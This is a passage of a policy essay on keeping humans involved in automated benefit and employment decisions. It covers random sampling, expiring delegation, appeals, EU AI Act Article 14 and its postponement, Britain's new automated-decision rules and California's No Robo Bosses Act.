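A government could instead have humans make all the rules and let software apply them. This works best for clear rules about facts that are easy to check, such as whether a claimant earned less than a certain amount last month. Citizens keep whatever part they had in writing the rules, and clerks can't deny a benefit to someone they dislike.

Having humans write the rules and software apply them fails when a rule requires judgment. Suppose the law offers extra help in "exceptional circumstances". Software that applies this phrase to 100,000 people has to decide what it means, which is much of what the human rule-makers were supposed to do. Legislators could define more of it in advance, but they won't foresee every case, and they may end up approving long lists of conditions that software drafted.

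One solution is to have software refer cases to a person when the rule doesn't clearly cover them. The office would then have to check which cases the software classifies as clear, since nobody would otherwise see the ones it misclassified. Robodebt also shows that software can do harm by correctly applying a bad rule, so somebody has to look at how the rule affects individual people.

### A random sample kept for humans

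Reserving a random sample of decisions for humans is the cheapest way to keep people in practice and to notice when the software gets worse. In the earlier example, 200 trained staff each decided 100 claims a year, for a total of 20,000 out of a million.

Choosing claimants by lottery may be unfair to them. If clerks get 8% of claims wrong and software gets 5% wrong, sending 20,000 claims a year to clerks causes 600 extra mistakes, all affecting people who never volunteered. The office could reduce this harm by running the software on the same files afterwards and having a senior official settle any disagreement. The sampled claimants might then get better decisions than everyone else. But clerks who know somebody will correct them may take less care, and they would get less practice at making a final decision.

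Random sampling also gives people little experience of rare cases. If one claim in 2,000 involves a tenant who has fled domestic violence, a sample of 20,000 would include about ten such claims, and nearly all of the 200 staff would go a year without seeing one. The office should therefore add hard cases to the sample, but exclude them when it estimates the software's overall error rate.

Sampling does nothing for the dignity of the other 980,000 claimants. It would be misleading to tell them that the office keeps humans involved.

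### Delegation that expires

A legislature could permit automation for, say, five years, after which decisions return to humans unless it votes to renew. This reverses the usual default of permanent delegation, under which automation continues if nobody does anything. Expiry is best for large transfers of power, such as letting software settle all benefit claims, because there are few enough such transfers for legislators to consider each one.

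Legislatures can renew expiring powers out of habit. In 2001 the US Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. It then extended some of them repeatedly, and the last of them lapsed only in 2020. An expiry date is also ineffective if nobody remains who can do the software's work, because legislators would have to renew its authority or stop paying benefits. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations regularly assess whether they have the expertise, institutional knowledge and working ways to deliberate that they would need to restore human decision-making. A legislature could make such an assessment a condition of renewal.

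Green's proposal is a good model for what legislators should ask at renewal, although it concerns the first adoption of a system. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for a decision, with evidence that it improves human decision-making and that any planned human oversight works. The agency couldn't use the algorithm until the justification had received public review and democratic approval. He would not allow an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or suits the decision badly, even with a human overseer.

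His reason is that human oversight can make a bad system easier to adopt. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the clerk who has the final say, then blame her when something goes wrong. Requiring justification in advance puts the burden on those who chose the system. But it would also slow the adoption of good systems, and a public review may attract mostly vendors and campaigners, so it makes sense only where the stakes are high.

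### A human appeal

The remaining option is to let software decide and give people a right to have a human reconsider the decision. This is best for decisions that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes are obvious to the person affected. A driver who gets a parking fine for a street she has never visited knows it is wrong, and waiting a month for a correction does her little harm.

Appeals are weaker for benefits decisions. Green points out that they put the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Suppose software decides 100,000 claims and wrongly refuses 4,000. If a quarter of those people appeal and reviewers correct four in five of their cases, 800 people get their money and 3,200 don't. The people who appeal are unlikely to be those most in need. If reviewers are bad at spotting the software's mistakes, even fewer people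 will get their money.

AI agents that write complaints may bring more people into the complaints system, but the German social courts' experience suggests they could also overwhelm it. The office could do more for people who never appeal by having a clerk consider each refusal before it takes effect.

An office can combine these options. Software could approve clear claims, while clerks consider the 20,000 it would refuse and a random 5,000 of the others. At 120 euros per claim, the clerks' work would cost 3 million euros a year instead of 12 million. Claimants would still need a way to appeal, since clerks make mistakes too.

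### The EU's delayed oversight rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for assessing job applicants and eligibility for public benefits. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much.

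Article 14 requires that a person be able to overrule the system, but it doesn't reserve most decisions for humans. A clerk who approves 200 refusals without opening a file may be using a system that meets this requirement. Under a separate article, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that those people have time to read the files. Making them aware of over-reliance is a weak safeguard, because even explicit instructions to verify the system's output don't eliminate over-reliance.

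Article 14 comes closest to reserving a decision for humans in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But the requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those fields can lead to someone being detained.

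These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before then. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

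Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Before the law passed, Soares (2026) reported in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that critics expected companies to rush products out before the rules started. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system released before December 2027 could stay exempt indefinitely.

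How many systems stay exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change. Vendors update AI products often, so an old hiring system might not stay exempt for long, but a company would have a reason to avoid improvements that brought the system under the law. The exemption is more limited for a benefits office, because systems meant for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030 even if they haven't changed significantly. Until then, the main EU protection against a fully automated refusal is Article 22 of the GDPR.

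### Britain's change from prohibition to challenge

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the old rules banned significant automated decisions, with exceptions, while the new ones allow them with safeguards. Inside Privacy reports that Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), likewise calls the new approach a right of challenge. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

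Under the safeguards, people must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Britain has therefore moved towards relying on appeals to a human, which do little for people who don't complain.

The Act's section on *Automated decision-making* defines "meaningful human involvement" fairly loosely. An organisation must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, but the definition sets no minimum review time per file and includes no test of whether the reviewer's judgment could have changed the result.

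The ICO is using guidance to fill in some of the detail, and published a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026 (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). In the accompanying draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An office can't prove compliance by showing that a human had access to the file, but how much more it must prove will depend on the guidance and the courts.

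### California's limits on automated firing

California has moved towards more human involvement, but only in certain decisions. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, issued by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office before the signing, called it the first such law in the United States.

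The law also covers employers who rely "primarily" on a system. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, they must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision, and they can't use the system's output if the reviewer doesn't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They must also tell the worker in writing that they relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision. Workers can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

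PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes the human's task as finding other evidence, such as performance reviews. The statute requires less, because the human may also use the data behind the system's output. If faulty timesheets give a warehouse worker a low productivity score, a manager could check the score against the same timesheets and find that it matches. Corroborating a decision is also easier than making one. A manager looking for support for a dismissal may find it without asking whether the worker deserves a second chance, so a corroborated dismissal wouldn't always pass the working test for a human decision.

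The statute doesn't define "primarily", so employers face much the same uncertainty as European lenders about how much reliance on a credit score is too much. The burden of proof helps workers. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline or fire a worker, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it met the requirements.

The basic penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review costs $100, an employer who skipped it would save money on average whenever the chance of a penalty was below 20%. But public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which could make violations much more expensive for a large employer. A union can waive the requirements in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions, including protection against algorithmic discrimination. This lets workers trade human review for something they value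 more, if the union represents them well.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Limiting the law to discipline and dismissal makes sense if human review should go where mistakes do the most harm. But software that rejects thousands of applicants can also do serious harm, and those applicants are less likely than a dismissed employee to learn that something went wrong.

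Another new California law, AB 1979, comes closer to reserving a decision for humans. PYMNTS reports that it bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Software can still advise professionals, so whether the judgment remains theirs will depend on how closely they follow the advice.

California will also start collecting information that could help measure automation. From January 2027, when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, the employer's notice must list the jobs affected, the functions it is automating and the technology involved. The state will publish summaries of these notices, according to National Law Review. The notices won't cover automation that happens without a mass layoff, such as when an office stops replacing clerks who retire.
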